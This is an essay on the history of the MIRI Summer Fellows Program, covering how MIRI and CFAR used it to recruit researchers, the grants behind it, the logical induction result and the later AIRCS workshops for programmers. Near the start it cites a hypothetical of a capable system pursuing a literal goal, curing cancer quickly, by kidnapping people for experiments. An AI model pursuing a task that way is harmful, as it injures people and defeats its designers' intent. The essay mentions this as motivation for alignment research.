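# The MIRI Summer Fellows Program in the recruiting strategy and funding of MIRI and CFAR

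## 2015: why MIRI and CFAR started a summer program

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was a free summer retreat for mathematicians and programmers interested in AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Two American nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), ran it each year from 2015 to 2019, calling it the AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP) in 2017 and 2018. MIRI, based in Berkeley, did mathematical research on aligning very capable AI and wanted more researchers. CFAR, which ran multi-day workshops on reasoning and decision-making, provided the teaching. The program trained participants and gave MIRI a few weeks to evaluate them.

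The two organisations drew on the same people. Most of MIRI's staff had attended a CFAR workshop, according to *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017). Andrew Critch, a cofounder of CFAR, joined MIRI's research team in September 2015. CFAR also taught from the Sequences, a series of essays on clear thinking by MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in May 2015, made the case to donors for its research that summer. He argued that a very capable system will pursue the goal its programmers wrote down, which may be very different from the one they intended (Soares 2015). For example, a system built to find a cancer cure quickly might determine that kidnapping people for experiments is the fastest method. Soares thought that engineers probably couldn't add safety at the last minute, so work on the theory had to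 start early, and that hardly anyone had started.

### A distant digit of pi

MIRI called its main line of research agent foundations. This was mathematics about how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, meant as groundwork for alignment. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* set out the problem areas, including decision theory and logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty concerns questions such as what probability a reasoner should give to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 before calculating that digit.

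Standard probability theory rules out the answer most people would give, which is about one in ten. If a statement A implies a statement B, the theory requires that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), since B must hold whenever A does. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) described a consequence of this rule in *Logical Induction*. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic any statement implies every truth of arithmetic. A perfect reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is anything else, the same argument forces the probability down to zero. So the theory allows doubt about things that take an observation to settle, such as a coin toss nobody has seen, but not about the result of a calculation nobody has done.

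This sort of doubt arises constantly when a machine has to predict what a computer program, perhaps its own, will do, because it has the code but lacks the time to run it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, conceded that practical systems would rely on heuristics and approximations. They hoped that engineers would build more reliable systems if they could compare those approximations with an idealised algorithm known to behave well. *MIRI's Approach*, an explainer from the 2015 fundraiser, similarly argues that researchers could have got quite far with neural networks while knowing no probability theory, but would have lacked the concepts to see what their systems could never learn.

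Research of this kind was hard to staff because nobody had agreed on what an answer would look like. Garrabrant and colleagues called this a major obstacle in the study of logical uncertainty. Without a solution, people listed properties a good reasoner should have and checked which ones it could have at the same time. One such property is calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of the claims a reasoner gives a 30% probability should turn out true. Someone who is excellent at proving a given theorem may not be able to help, since much of the job is deciding which theorem would be worth proving.

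MIRI had a research team of three when the 2015 program began. CFAR reported that Soares considered the team "heavily talent constrained" from 2013 to 2016, meaning that if a researcher had not joined, MIRI would most likely have had no one to take their place. Soares told donors that the open problems were valuable in themselves and also useful for drawing mathematicians and computer scientists into the subject.

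### From participant to researcher

The organisers' writing suggests how the program was meant to work. CFAR's review of 2015 described the purpose as finding and developing mathematical talent that might be relevant to AI safety. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) describes the last edition, which began with an overview of CFAR's reasoning techniques, followed by a broad grounding in MIRI's view of AI safety. Participants and MIRI staff then spent several days researching open questions together. After that, MIRI could make offers.

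The organisers looked for applicants with mathematical aptitude and knowledge, set no formal prerequisites and held interviews. They assumed that able mathematicians who did not yet work on alignment would spend part of a summer on it, and that an interview could identify the right ones. In planning the teaching, they assumed that people can change their habits of reasoning within days, that better habits lead to better research, and that MIRI's view of the problem was sound enough to be worth teaching.

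MIRI also used the shared research to evaluate potential hires, betting that it would learn more about a candidate from a few days of joint work on an unsolved problem than from a degree or a list of papers. It could then hire the strongest participants or keep collaborating with them from a distance. For the program to reduce the risk from AI, MIRI needed money for salaries, and the recruits had to be people who would otherwise have done something less useful. Agent foundations also had to matter for the AI systems that companies eventually built, which no summer program could test.

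By the end of 2014, CFAR had workshops that participants liked, and it wanted proof that they did some good in the world. Its central goal for 2015 was a "minimum strategic product", a demonstration that its training could sometimes lead people to do direct work on an important problem where talent was scarce. Alignment research fitted that description well, since MIRI had a research team of three and a director eager to hire. CFAR mostly dropped its other declared goals for the year to run the program.

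MIRI already had one example of CFAR's methods helping it recruit a researcher. Benya Fallenstein had collaborated with MIRI while at the University of Vienna, and MIRI had discussed hiring her full-time, but she was very hesitant, for reasons she found hard to put into words. In July 2013 she attended a CFAR workshop. Shortly afterwards, while talking with a CFAR staff member, she worked out why leaving her PhD program felt so bad, partly by using goal factoring, a CFAR technique for identifying the separate goals behind a choice. The drawbacks turned out to be fixable, and she joined MIRI in March 2014 as its first major research hire since it had narrowed its mission to technical work.

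That hire led to another. Soares joined MIRI as a researcher in 2014, after a MIRI research workshop, because Fallenstein had asked about him. He guessed that without her he would have taken at least a couple of years longer to get involved. About a year later he was running the organisation. CFAR used the case again as the example profile in its 2017 impact report.

As evidence for the summer program, though, this example covers only the last step of recruitment. Fallenstein already knew the field and MIRI already wanted to recruit her when CFAR helped remove an obstacle. This seems to have been common. In the 2017 report, CFAR looked at 12 alumni who did direct work on AI safety and found that all of them had known of the topic before they attended, and that it was already a major focus for eight.

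### Three weeks in July

The first program ran from 7 to 26 July 2015, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. It was free to those invited, and people in exceptional financial need could get help with travel. CFAR would go ahead only if it found at least 14 good participants. The organisers admitted that the program was a last-minute idea. They had considered waiting a year because most people had presumably already made summer plans, but they went ahead when the applications looked better than they had feared.

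The organisers also thought they could not have planned such a program a year earlier. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014 and brought the long-term risks of AI to a wide audience. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, gathered leading AI researchers in Puerto Rico to discuss safety, and Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants. The organisers concluded that strong mathematicians who would have been hard to interest before were now applying, and that CFAR, which sold workshops to a general audience, could now run a program for MIRI with less harm to its broad appeal. One sceptic replied that most of the likely applicants had probably cared about AI risk before it became respectable, which is a fair point given what CFAR later found about its own alumni.

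The organisers set out to raise participants "as far as possible in four skills". The announcement for the 2018 edition, *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, lists them:

1. CFAR's applied rationality techniques, from both its introductory and its more advanced workshops.
2. Careful reasoning about the foundations of AI and other philosophically slippery subjects, in the manner of the Sequences. Anthropics, the study of what follows from the fact that one exists as an observer, is one of the examples.
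3. Forecasting how AI will develop and what various attempts at alignment would achieve, with *Superintelligence* as the model.
4. Technical alignment research, with attention to one's own habits of thought while doing it. This part came with crash courses in logical uncertainty, decision theory and reflection (how a system can reason about itself).

Only the last item is research training in the usual sense, and the mix reflects who designed the course. CFAR found that the new audience changed how it taught, because the participants were trying to model mind-like processes and insisted on knowing exactly what their instructors meant.

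MIRI covered the program's costs and paid CFAR another $85,000 for developing the curriculum and running the program. That was a large sum for CFAR, whose operating costs averaged about $40,000 a month in 2015. It was nearly three times the roughly $31,000 that CFAR made, after expenses, from each of the four standard workshops it ran that year (its mainline workshops, for a general audience).

### Paying for the recruits

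MIRI asked its donors for money to hire new researchers while the fellows program was still in session. In *MIRI's Targets 1 and 2* (2015), posted on 18 July, it wrote that the first $250,000 would let it hire the best candidates from the program and from six research workshops it was holding that summer. It expected to hire one to three people, who would join its three existing researchers and two about to start, making a team of six to eight. With $500,000, the team could grow to about ten.

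In its main appeal, MIRI (2015) said that if it raised $1.5 million, its third target, it would begin to reach past the "small but dedicated community" of mathematicians and computer scientists already interested in its work, and would hire someone to spend much of their time recruiting top mathematicians around the world. The summer program, a retreat advertised a few weeks ahead, largely to readers of a rationality forum, was a much cheaper way to recruit, and it mostly drew on the existing community.

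The appeal raised $631,957 from 263 donors, well past its second target, and was MIRI's largest fundraiser up to then. MIRI based its plans for 2016 on this result. In December, MIRI (2015) projected a budget of $1,825,000 for the year, including $150,000 to pay new researchers and $250,000 for research events such as fellows programs and workshops.

### The hire and the result

At the end of August, MIRI (2015) announced that it would hire Scott Garrabrant, a doctoral student in mathematics at UCLA whom it called "one of the most impressive attendees" of the program. He started in December.

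Garrabrant also knew MIRI before the program. He had made progress on some of its problems as a graduate student, and at its first workshop of 2015 he had proposed a conjecture that others later refuted. By his account, the fellows program changed his plan. He had a year of graduate school left and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. After the program he committed to MIRI and finished his PhD in five months. He guessed that if he had not attended, he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc. By that guess, which is the best available estimate, the program gained MIRI about six months of his time and removed some chance of losing him altogether.

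Around the turn of the year, MIRI's team split logical uncertainty into two subproblems, according to its review of 2015 (MIRI, 2016). One was to make a reasoner's probabilities respect known relations between claims, so that the probabilities of two claims that cannot both be true never add up to more than 100%. The other was to make those probabilities reflect statistical regularities, such as the digits of pi appearing equally often. MIRI had an algorithm for each, but the two seemed incompatible.

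*Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant and four coauthors released in September 2016, met both demands. The paper treats a probability as a market price. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell at whatever price it has set. A reasoner is good if no quickly computable trading strategy can exploit its prices for unlimited profit at limited risk. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell a share each time and pay out $1 on about one digit in ten, gaining an average of 20 cents a share indefinitely. To prevent this, the reasoner has to bring its prices to around 10 cents, which is the common-sense answer, unless the digits follow some pattern that a fast program could find.

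Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm meeting this standard exists, but it wastes computing resources and offers only poor guarantees about how soon its beliefs become good. They called the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Soares nonetheless ranked logical induction as MIRI's most important research result in five years. The summer program deserves some of the credit, since two of the five authors, Garrabrant and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had attended in 2015, and in the 2017 version of the paper the five thanked the program's attendees as a group for their contributions.

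Benson-Tilsen's case is closer to what the organisers intended. He was a graduate student in logic at Berkeley, already interested in AI safety, who had assumed that he needed several more years of education before he could contribute. The program persuaded him that he did not have to wait for permission, and he became a research associate, a role that MIRI made paid after the fundraiser. Another participant, Eric Bruylant, was in the Bay Area for the program when he heard about Arbital, a start-up building an online platform for discussing complex subjects. He joined it in 2016.

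Soares told CFAR that the program had been "a resounding success" and had led directly to "multiple MIRI hires". Those hires are hard to identify. MIRI hired four full-time researchers in 2015, and Garrabrant is the only one either organisation described as a participant. Patrick LaVictoire had joined in March, before the program existed. Jessica Taylor had decided on MIRI after a CFAR workshop in January, and Critch had helped to found CFAR. MIRI did credit its summer events with a second job offer, to Mihály Bárász, but he had attended its workshops since the earliest ones, and he delayed his start. Perhaps Soares was counting associates such as Benson-Tilsen.

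CFAR had little evidence beyond this testimonial from its client. It had devised a measure of how strategically useful participants were before and after its training, but found it too unwieldy and awkward to apply to people regularly. It had not checked whether it met two of its five goals for the year. The staff felt that they had left "a lot of opportunity on the table" in July, and they intended to make use of it at a second program the next summer.

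## 2016 and 2017: Open Philanthropy's first grant and CFAR's turn to AI safety

CFAR's 2015 winter fundraiser went poorly and left it with very little in reserve. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $1,035,000 over two years. At CFAR's 2015 rate of spending, this would have covered its operating costs for both years. Open Philanthropy was interested in CFAR's workshops mainly because they drew people into effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Reducing the risks of advanced AI was also one of Open Philanthropy's priorities, and CFAR wanted to bring more people into that work.

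Of the total, $120,000 paid for the pilot of EuroSPARC, an eight-day summer camp in Europe for mathematically gifted high school students. The other $915,000 was for workshops and for CFAR itself. CFAR planned to spend $720,000 of that on organisational improvements, such as higher salaries, an operations hire and outside accountants. Open Philanthropy thought CFAR's management and operations fell below the standard it normally expected of grantees and had improved only a little in two years, but it hoped the money would help.

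Open Philanthropy cited the 2015 summer program as one of three cases in which CFAR had plausibly steered people towards valuable work. The others were the founding of the Future of Life Institute and the success of Wave, a start-up that cuts the cost of sending money abroad. Open Philanthropy also called the program a "possible exception" to CFAR's limited improvement, because it understood that MIRI had recruited staff there.

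Open Philanthropy was less sure how valuable those recruits were. When it decided on the grant, it guessed that helping MIRI hire researchers might be quite valuable. By the time it published its reasons for the grant, it had finished evaluating MIRI, and its estimate of that value was "substantially lower", though still very uncertain.

### What a MIRI researcher was worth

MIRI chose five agent foundations results from the previous 18 months for the evaluation. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more hire would contribute much. This made the review partly a test of the summer program. Garrabrant, the program's best-documented hire, coauthored two of the papers and was mainly responsible for a third result, logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

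Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the four papers so that two advisors reviewed each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its program officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research and how it might make AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

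Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the five results together to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisors generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

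MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not MIRI had made real progress, unless they had far more time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, the low marks for progress mean little. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to these reviews and admitted that few people were clearly qualified to judge. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic.

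Because of the evaluation, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much less than it had considered giving. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, but settled on $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. The grant was partly meant to recognize MIRI's past work, since MIRI had been writing in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was. It also compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

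Another reason for the grant was that Open Philanthropy expected it to increase the number of people doing careful technical work on AI safety, generally without taking them away from the top AI labs, where it guessed they would do more good. This is also a reason to run a summer program, and a funder could want MIRI to bring people into the field even if it doubted agent foundations.

MIRI (2016) announced the grant in September as its largest to date. Together with a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, the grant would help MIRI double its research team again if other donors kept giving as they had in 2015.

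### One good review

The outside academics had not seen logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential while the academics were being recruited. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing it presented. Later, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation gave Open Philanthropy a very positive review of the result. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone of similar standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

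Largely because of that review, Open Philanthropy renewed its support sooner than it had expected. It recommended $3,750,000 over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), it wrote that its advisors' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research, but that it now had a much stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement, since it had by then funded several other AI safety projects.

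The new grant was $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016. The summer program was only a small part of the reason for the grant. Garrabrant, who led the work that impressed the reviewer, thought he would probably have joined MIRI anyway, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally make a grant of this size based on one review.

### CFAR chooses a cause

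Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, took over from Julia Galef as its president in 2016, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. That December she announced that CFAR would concentrate on people who might help humanity survive the arrival of very capable AI. She had three groups in mind:

- graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI who cared about safety and wanted to think better
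- effective altruists, many of them students, who were deciding on a career
- "rationality geeks", who wanted to understand how good thinking works and apply it to subjects as confusing as AI safety

Salamon (2016), in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, argued that the number of people who supported AI safety mattered less than "our collective epistemology", or how well people form beliefs together. On this view, convincing another thousand people that AI is dangerous would achieve little, because nobody yet knew what to tell them to do: "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." CFAR would therefore teach general thinking skills and not promote its own views on AI strategy.

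Salamon called the approach "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happened, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. One commenter pointed out that lower scores are better, so a good forecaster would not want to boost one. When someone else asked whether the Brier score was definitely the best measure of accuracy, Salamon said that the name was just a pun and that she meant improving people's accuracy instead of promoting a view.

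The announcement gave no evidence for the claim about what was holding the field back. The claim is slightly at odds with MIRI's complaint that it was short of researchers, though they could both be true if the shortage was of people who could make progress on questions nobody knew how to answer. The summer program was an attempt to find such people.

CFAR kept its public workshops for the time being. Salamon expected to spend about as much time developing them as before, though the emphasis would move to more targeted programs. She thought an independent community of people doing varied things improved the methods CFAR taught. And despite the grant, CFAR still relied on workshop fees for part of its operating budget.

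### The case for staying neutral

Several of the critics agreed with Salamon that AI safety was incredibly important, but told her that CFAR should therefore remain neutral, because an explicit focus would put off some of the people it might otherwise reach. The organisers of the 2015 program had also worried that working for MIRI might narrow CFAR's appeal.

In a reply to *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, a participant who had really enjoyed a workshop that May wrote that they had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. They were very sceptical of much of MIRI's work and uncomfortable about being associated with AI safety, which they thought had a huge image problem.

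Salamon came closest to answering this when she changed her wording. After an open house, she had added a note to the announcement saying "our aim is explicitly AI Safety". Another commenter, who thought AI safety important but worried about the framing, persuaded her to delete it, but warned that many readers would take that message from the post anyway. A third person then admitted misreading the title as "CFAR's new focus: AI safety".

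The commenter who objected to the framing also feared that participants would feel pressure to accept that AI safety mattered, when CFAR should be getting them to think it through. A lawyer who had attended one of the first CFAR camps, in 2011, argued that if the staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people who put AI risk first, they would be tempted to develop and teach only the methods of reasoning that led to that conclusion. The lawyer doubted that anyone would notice, because only technical experts could judge progress on AI risk, and CFAR was proposing to train those experts. Progress against climate change was easier to check, since anyone could look up the average global temperature.

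In her follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon promised that CFAR would give participants all the information they wanted, even if the staff thought it misleading. It would also introduce them to skilled thinkers of any opinion and avoid any technique that would work less well if participants knew how it worked. These are good rules against manipulation, but they do less to address the lawyer's worry, because a staff that agrees on the conclusion could follow them all and still be slow to notice what its methods leave out. Avoiding promoting opinions was particularly hard at the summer program, since the 2019 edition included a broad grounding in MIRI's view of AI safety.

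The commenter who had worried about pressure suggested having two organisations. CFAR would keep teaching general rationality and a new group would work on reasoning about AI, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Salamon guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff for a good standalone rationality organisation, and wrote that CFAR was too small to promote every use of rationality equally without "horrible dilution". She did mention a small spinoff called Convergence, in which Galef would help effective altruists and people in technology and academia work through disagreements, and which would take no position on AI. The commenter expected the shortage of money and staff to end within a few years and thought the neutral organisation should keep the CFAR name.

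Salamon admitted she had "goofed this up" with two of her cofounders, Galef and Valentine Smith, who had joined in 2012 intending to build a neutral organisation. She attributed most of this to poor planning and said a simpler mission would make it easier to be straightforward with people.

One supporter made a better case for the change than the announcement had. The supporter argued that people who know everyone around them is committed to AI safety can make plans that depend on each other, and that they lose this confidence if the organisation presents itself as neutral. The lawyer was happy for CFAR to run some seminars for AI researchers, but thought this gain, which neither of them could measure, was too small to justify giving up the rest.

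Two commenters, including the lawyer, said they would stop or probably stop their modest donations. The other promised to give more than before to any neutral replacement. At least one reader intended to keep donating. Salamon told someone who was planning a gift to MIRI that both organisations were "very good buys this year". The lost donations were probably small compared with the Open Philanthropy grant, which came from a funder that already valued CFAR's work on AI.

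### Counting changed careers

CFAR published a new mission statement the same month, describing its trainees as people "in an unusually good position to help the world". In the discussion of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)*, readers asked whether CFAR had evidence for this and how its earlier AI workshops had turned out. When deciding whether to renew the grant, Open Philanthropy planned to check whether CFAR had published measures of its impact, especially of significant changes in its alumni's plans.

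For its January 2017 case studies, CFAR asked alumni to guess what they would have done without it. LaVictoire, a MIRI researcher, thought CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%. Taylor thought she would probably have joined MIRI eventually, but put the chance that she wouldn't have at between 10% and 50%. Soares attributed 5–10% of MIRI's total research output to the personal effectiveness its staff had gained from CFAR.

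These are guesses by people close to CFAR, and CFAR chose whom to ask. They also aren't evidence for the summer program in particular, since LaVictoire and Taylor had both come through other CFAR workshops. Taylor later led MIRI's new research on machine learning, which Soares thought would probably not have existed without her. Open Philanthropy had named that research as a reason to hope MIRI's work would improve.

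Later in 2017, CFAR published a broader study. It had surveyed its alumni in May 2016 and again, with more detailed questions, in June 2017, asking whether CFAR had increased their positive impact on the world and how. Its staff then read the answers and counted a person as having an "increase in expected impact" if all three of these seemed true:

1. The person's current path was high-impact.
2. It was substantially better than their previous path.
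3. CFAR had played a significant role in the change.

A donor could qualify by giving an extra $5,000 to effective charities because of CFAR. Of 894 alumni, 159 (about 18%) met the standard. CFAR sorted these 159 by their main type of work.

| Main type of work | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donations | 32 |
| Moving towards a technical AI safety career, with no job or track record in it yet | 28 |
| Other careers in effective altruism | 27 |
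| Effective altruism or AI organisations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| Working at or with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR or its camps for students | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

The table shows that MIRI accounted for fewer than one in ten of the successes. Almost twice as many people were preparing for technical work on AI safety, and CFAR counted them as successes because of the work it expected them to do. The study counted careers and donations but did not test reasoning, although Salamon had argued a year earlier that the quality of people's reasoning mattered more than the number who acted on AI safety.

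The staff estimated how much each person's impact had grown on a scale from 0.1 to 10. They then compared mainline workshops with CFAR's AI-focused programs, which were the summer fellows program, a workshop on AI safety strategy and a program for machine learning researchers. Participants in the AI-focused programs scored about 3.3 times as high on average.

That figure is the midpoint of two estimates, because many people had attended more than one program and CFAR couldn't easily tell which had influenced them. If someone with a score of 6 had gone to a mainline workshop and then to the summer program, CFAR's first method, which gave a ratio of 3.7, credited all 6 points to each event. Its second method, which gave 2.9, credited them only to the workshop, because it came first.

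Both methods compare people who were already different when they arrived. The summer program interviewed applicants and looked for mathematical ability. Among all CFAR participants, 32% of those already involved in effective altruism or the rationality community showed an increase in impact, compared with 14% of the rest. If the AI programs drew more participants from that community, they would have scored higher even if their teaching was no better. CFAR acknowledged that its predictors might not be causes, but it had no comparison group, such as applicants it had narrowly rejected.

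The scores also depended on what CFAR considered valuable. On average, it gave the highest scores to people whose main contribution was working with MIRI or other AI and effective altruism organisations, the kind of work a program built to recruit for MIRI would lead to. Someone who shared Open Philanthropy's 2016 doubts about MIRI's research would have scored those recruits lower. The cap of 10 also made the scores rough. CFAR thought people's impact varied by more than a factor of a hundred and couldn't say whether some deserved a 10, an 80 or a 200.

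About half the alumni didn't answer the survey. A quarter of those who did gave too little information to judge, and CFAR counted them as showing no increase. The total of 159 is therefore probably too low. The effect on the ratio is less clear, but the ratio would be too high if participants in the AI programs stayed in closer touch with CFAR and answered more often. The ratio also doesn't account for cost. The 2015 summer program lasted nearly three weeks and MIRI paid for all of it, while mainline workshops took a few days and earned CFAR money.

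CFAR's interviews offer somewhat better evidence. In July 2017 CFAR approached 29 of the alumni it considered most influential, leaving out those whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR. Two didn't respond or didn't want a profile, and CFAR dropped five more because CFAR seemed to have made little difference to them. The staff wrote profiles of about two pages on the other 22 and asked each person to check theirs. They asked alumni what "counterfactual you" would be doing, partly because a polite person can answer that question without giving CFAR credit. The staff judged that 13 of the 22 had gained at least as much impact as an effective altruism organisation would get from a new hire.

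Nine of the 22 did technical work on AI safety, and for four of them an AI-focused program was the most influential part of their contact with CFAR. Only about one in nine of CFAR's programs focused on AI, so this result counts in favour of the AI-focused ones. But everyone CFAR profiled for direct work on AI safety had already known of the subject, and CFAR had marked most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. CFAR interviewed only people who seemed to be successes, so the interviews could not show whether it had drawn anyone away from better work.

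CFAR concluded that its AI-focused programs, and participants who were already interested in AI safety, were disproportionately likely to have a high impact. It used the results to help decide what sorts of people to look for. The two patterns may have a single cause, since people who apply to a program on AI safety are usually interested in AI safety already.

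## 2018 to early 2020: workshops for programmers and the grants behind them

At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten new research staff within two years. The summer program met only once a year and mostly attracted mathematicians, but many of the people MIRI now wanted were programmers. In February 2018, MIRI and CFAR began a series of short workshops for programmers, called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). These workshops soon took up more of CFAR's time than the summer program did.

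### Why MIRI wanted programmers

For years, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician. According to *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had since come up with lines of research that involved writing software to test the team's intuitions, and MIRI now thought good engineers could help it make progress.

One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The finished network may work very well without anyone knowing how. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand and direct. It wasn't trying to match existing methods on speed or ease of use. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language that appeals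 to people who like mathematical abstraction.

Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By 20, he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out, and he was no longer confused. He believed people were still confused in this way about what it means to aim an AI system at a goal. Agent foundations had the same purpose. Soares warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

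MIRI had needed to hire people whose taste in research problems closely matched its own. Soares thought the new work gave researchers more guidance on what to work on, so MIRI could relax this requirement somewhat. It was looking for people about as capable as a high-end Google programmer, and it didn't require a PhD, research experience or a background in machine learning.

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it decided to release them. He expected this to make it harder to attract researchers and to judge their ability by working with them. Garrabrant had started on MIRI's published problems from outside, but a programmer couldn't do that with secret research. Meeting the staff therefore mattered more, and Soares recommended AIRCS as one way to do it.

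He also wrote that MIRI wasn't trying to build up the field, since most other people worried about AI were already doing that. This is hard to reconcile with the workshops. That September, MIRI (2018) had said it ran its recruiting programs partly to get more people doing alignment research in general, and Soares himself said AIRCS had a wider scope than hiring for MIRI.

### AIRCS and the summer program

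Each AIRCS workshop lasted four and a half days and had about 15 participants. CFAR had tried something similar in September 2016, when it added a day on alignment to a standard workshop for machine learning researchers. AIRCS had smaller groups to allow more one-on-one conversation, and MIRI helped run it.

About half the curriculum was CFAR's material on reasoning, and the other half was about alignment. In a progress report that December, CFAR (2019) said the workshops existed mainly to benefit MIRI's research but also covered other people's approaches. One was Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to train AI systems in stages, where a person works with several copies of the current system to produce training material for the next one.

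Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer who joined MIRI in 2018, chose the participants, admitting only people he thought were probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar, a judgement that Soares cheerfully called arbitrary. MIRI recruited heavily among programmers who used functional languages such as Haskell. According to MIRI's application page, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the workshops were free, and the organisers also paid for lodging and for travel from anywhere in the world. Most of the staff came from MIRI and CFAR, and the workshops took place at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, California.

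The summer program continued alongside AIRCS. By 2019 the two differed as follows.

| | AIRCS | Summer program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four and a half days | About two weeks |
| Frequency | Eight workshops in 2019 | Once a year |
| Participants | About 15 per workshop | 31 in 2019 |
| Main subject | Computer science and AI risk | Mathematics, especially embedded agency |
| Intended for | Programmers, with or without a previous interest in AI safety | Mathematicians and others who wanted to do alignment research |

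By 2018, MIRI's agent foundations work focused on embedded agency, the problem of describing a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world.

These figures suggest that MIRI met roughly 120 people through AIRCS in 2019, about four times as many as through the summer program. But AIRCS attendees spent only about a quarter more days there in total than the summer fellows spent at their program (some 540 participant-days, compared with 434), so MIRI saw much less of each person. A summer fellow had time to try a research problem with the staff, which was how the 2015 program was supposed to reveal talent. AIRCS worked more as a first meeting, which MIRI could follow with a job trial.

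Ben Weinstein-Raun, a software engineer from the self-driving car company Cruise Automation, was the first workshop participant whose hiring MIRI announced. By the end of 2019 MIRI was drawing most of its hires and job trials from AIRCS. It planned ten workshops for 2020 and was considering a shorter summer program.

### Two summers of mathematics

The summer program had meanwhile become much harder to get into. In 2018 more than 170 people applied for 30 places, compared with 50 applicants for 20 places the year before. The 2018 program was also more mathematical than earlier ones, and MIRI thought it did better at getting people to work on alignment problems and keep collaborating afterwards. Six research interns attended as part of a ten-week stay at MIRI.

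On 10 July 2018 everyone at the program spent the day writing up their ideas for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (2018) collects the 28 resulting posts. The posts helped MIRI judge participants and gave outsiders a rare look at work done at a MIRI event after MIRI had stopped publishing most of its own work.

The 2018 program also seems to have led to a widely discussed paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Evan Hubinger, one of its authors, recalled in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* that he heard people at a summer program discuss "optimization daemons", then looked into the problem and wrote the paper with some other participants. He didn't give the year, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2018) listed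 him among MIRI's participants at a workshop for interns in August 2018, and MIRI was calling the paper forthcoming by the end of that year. The acknowledgements in the online version, *Risks from Learned Optimization* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, name individual people but don't mention the program.

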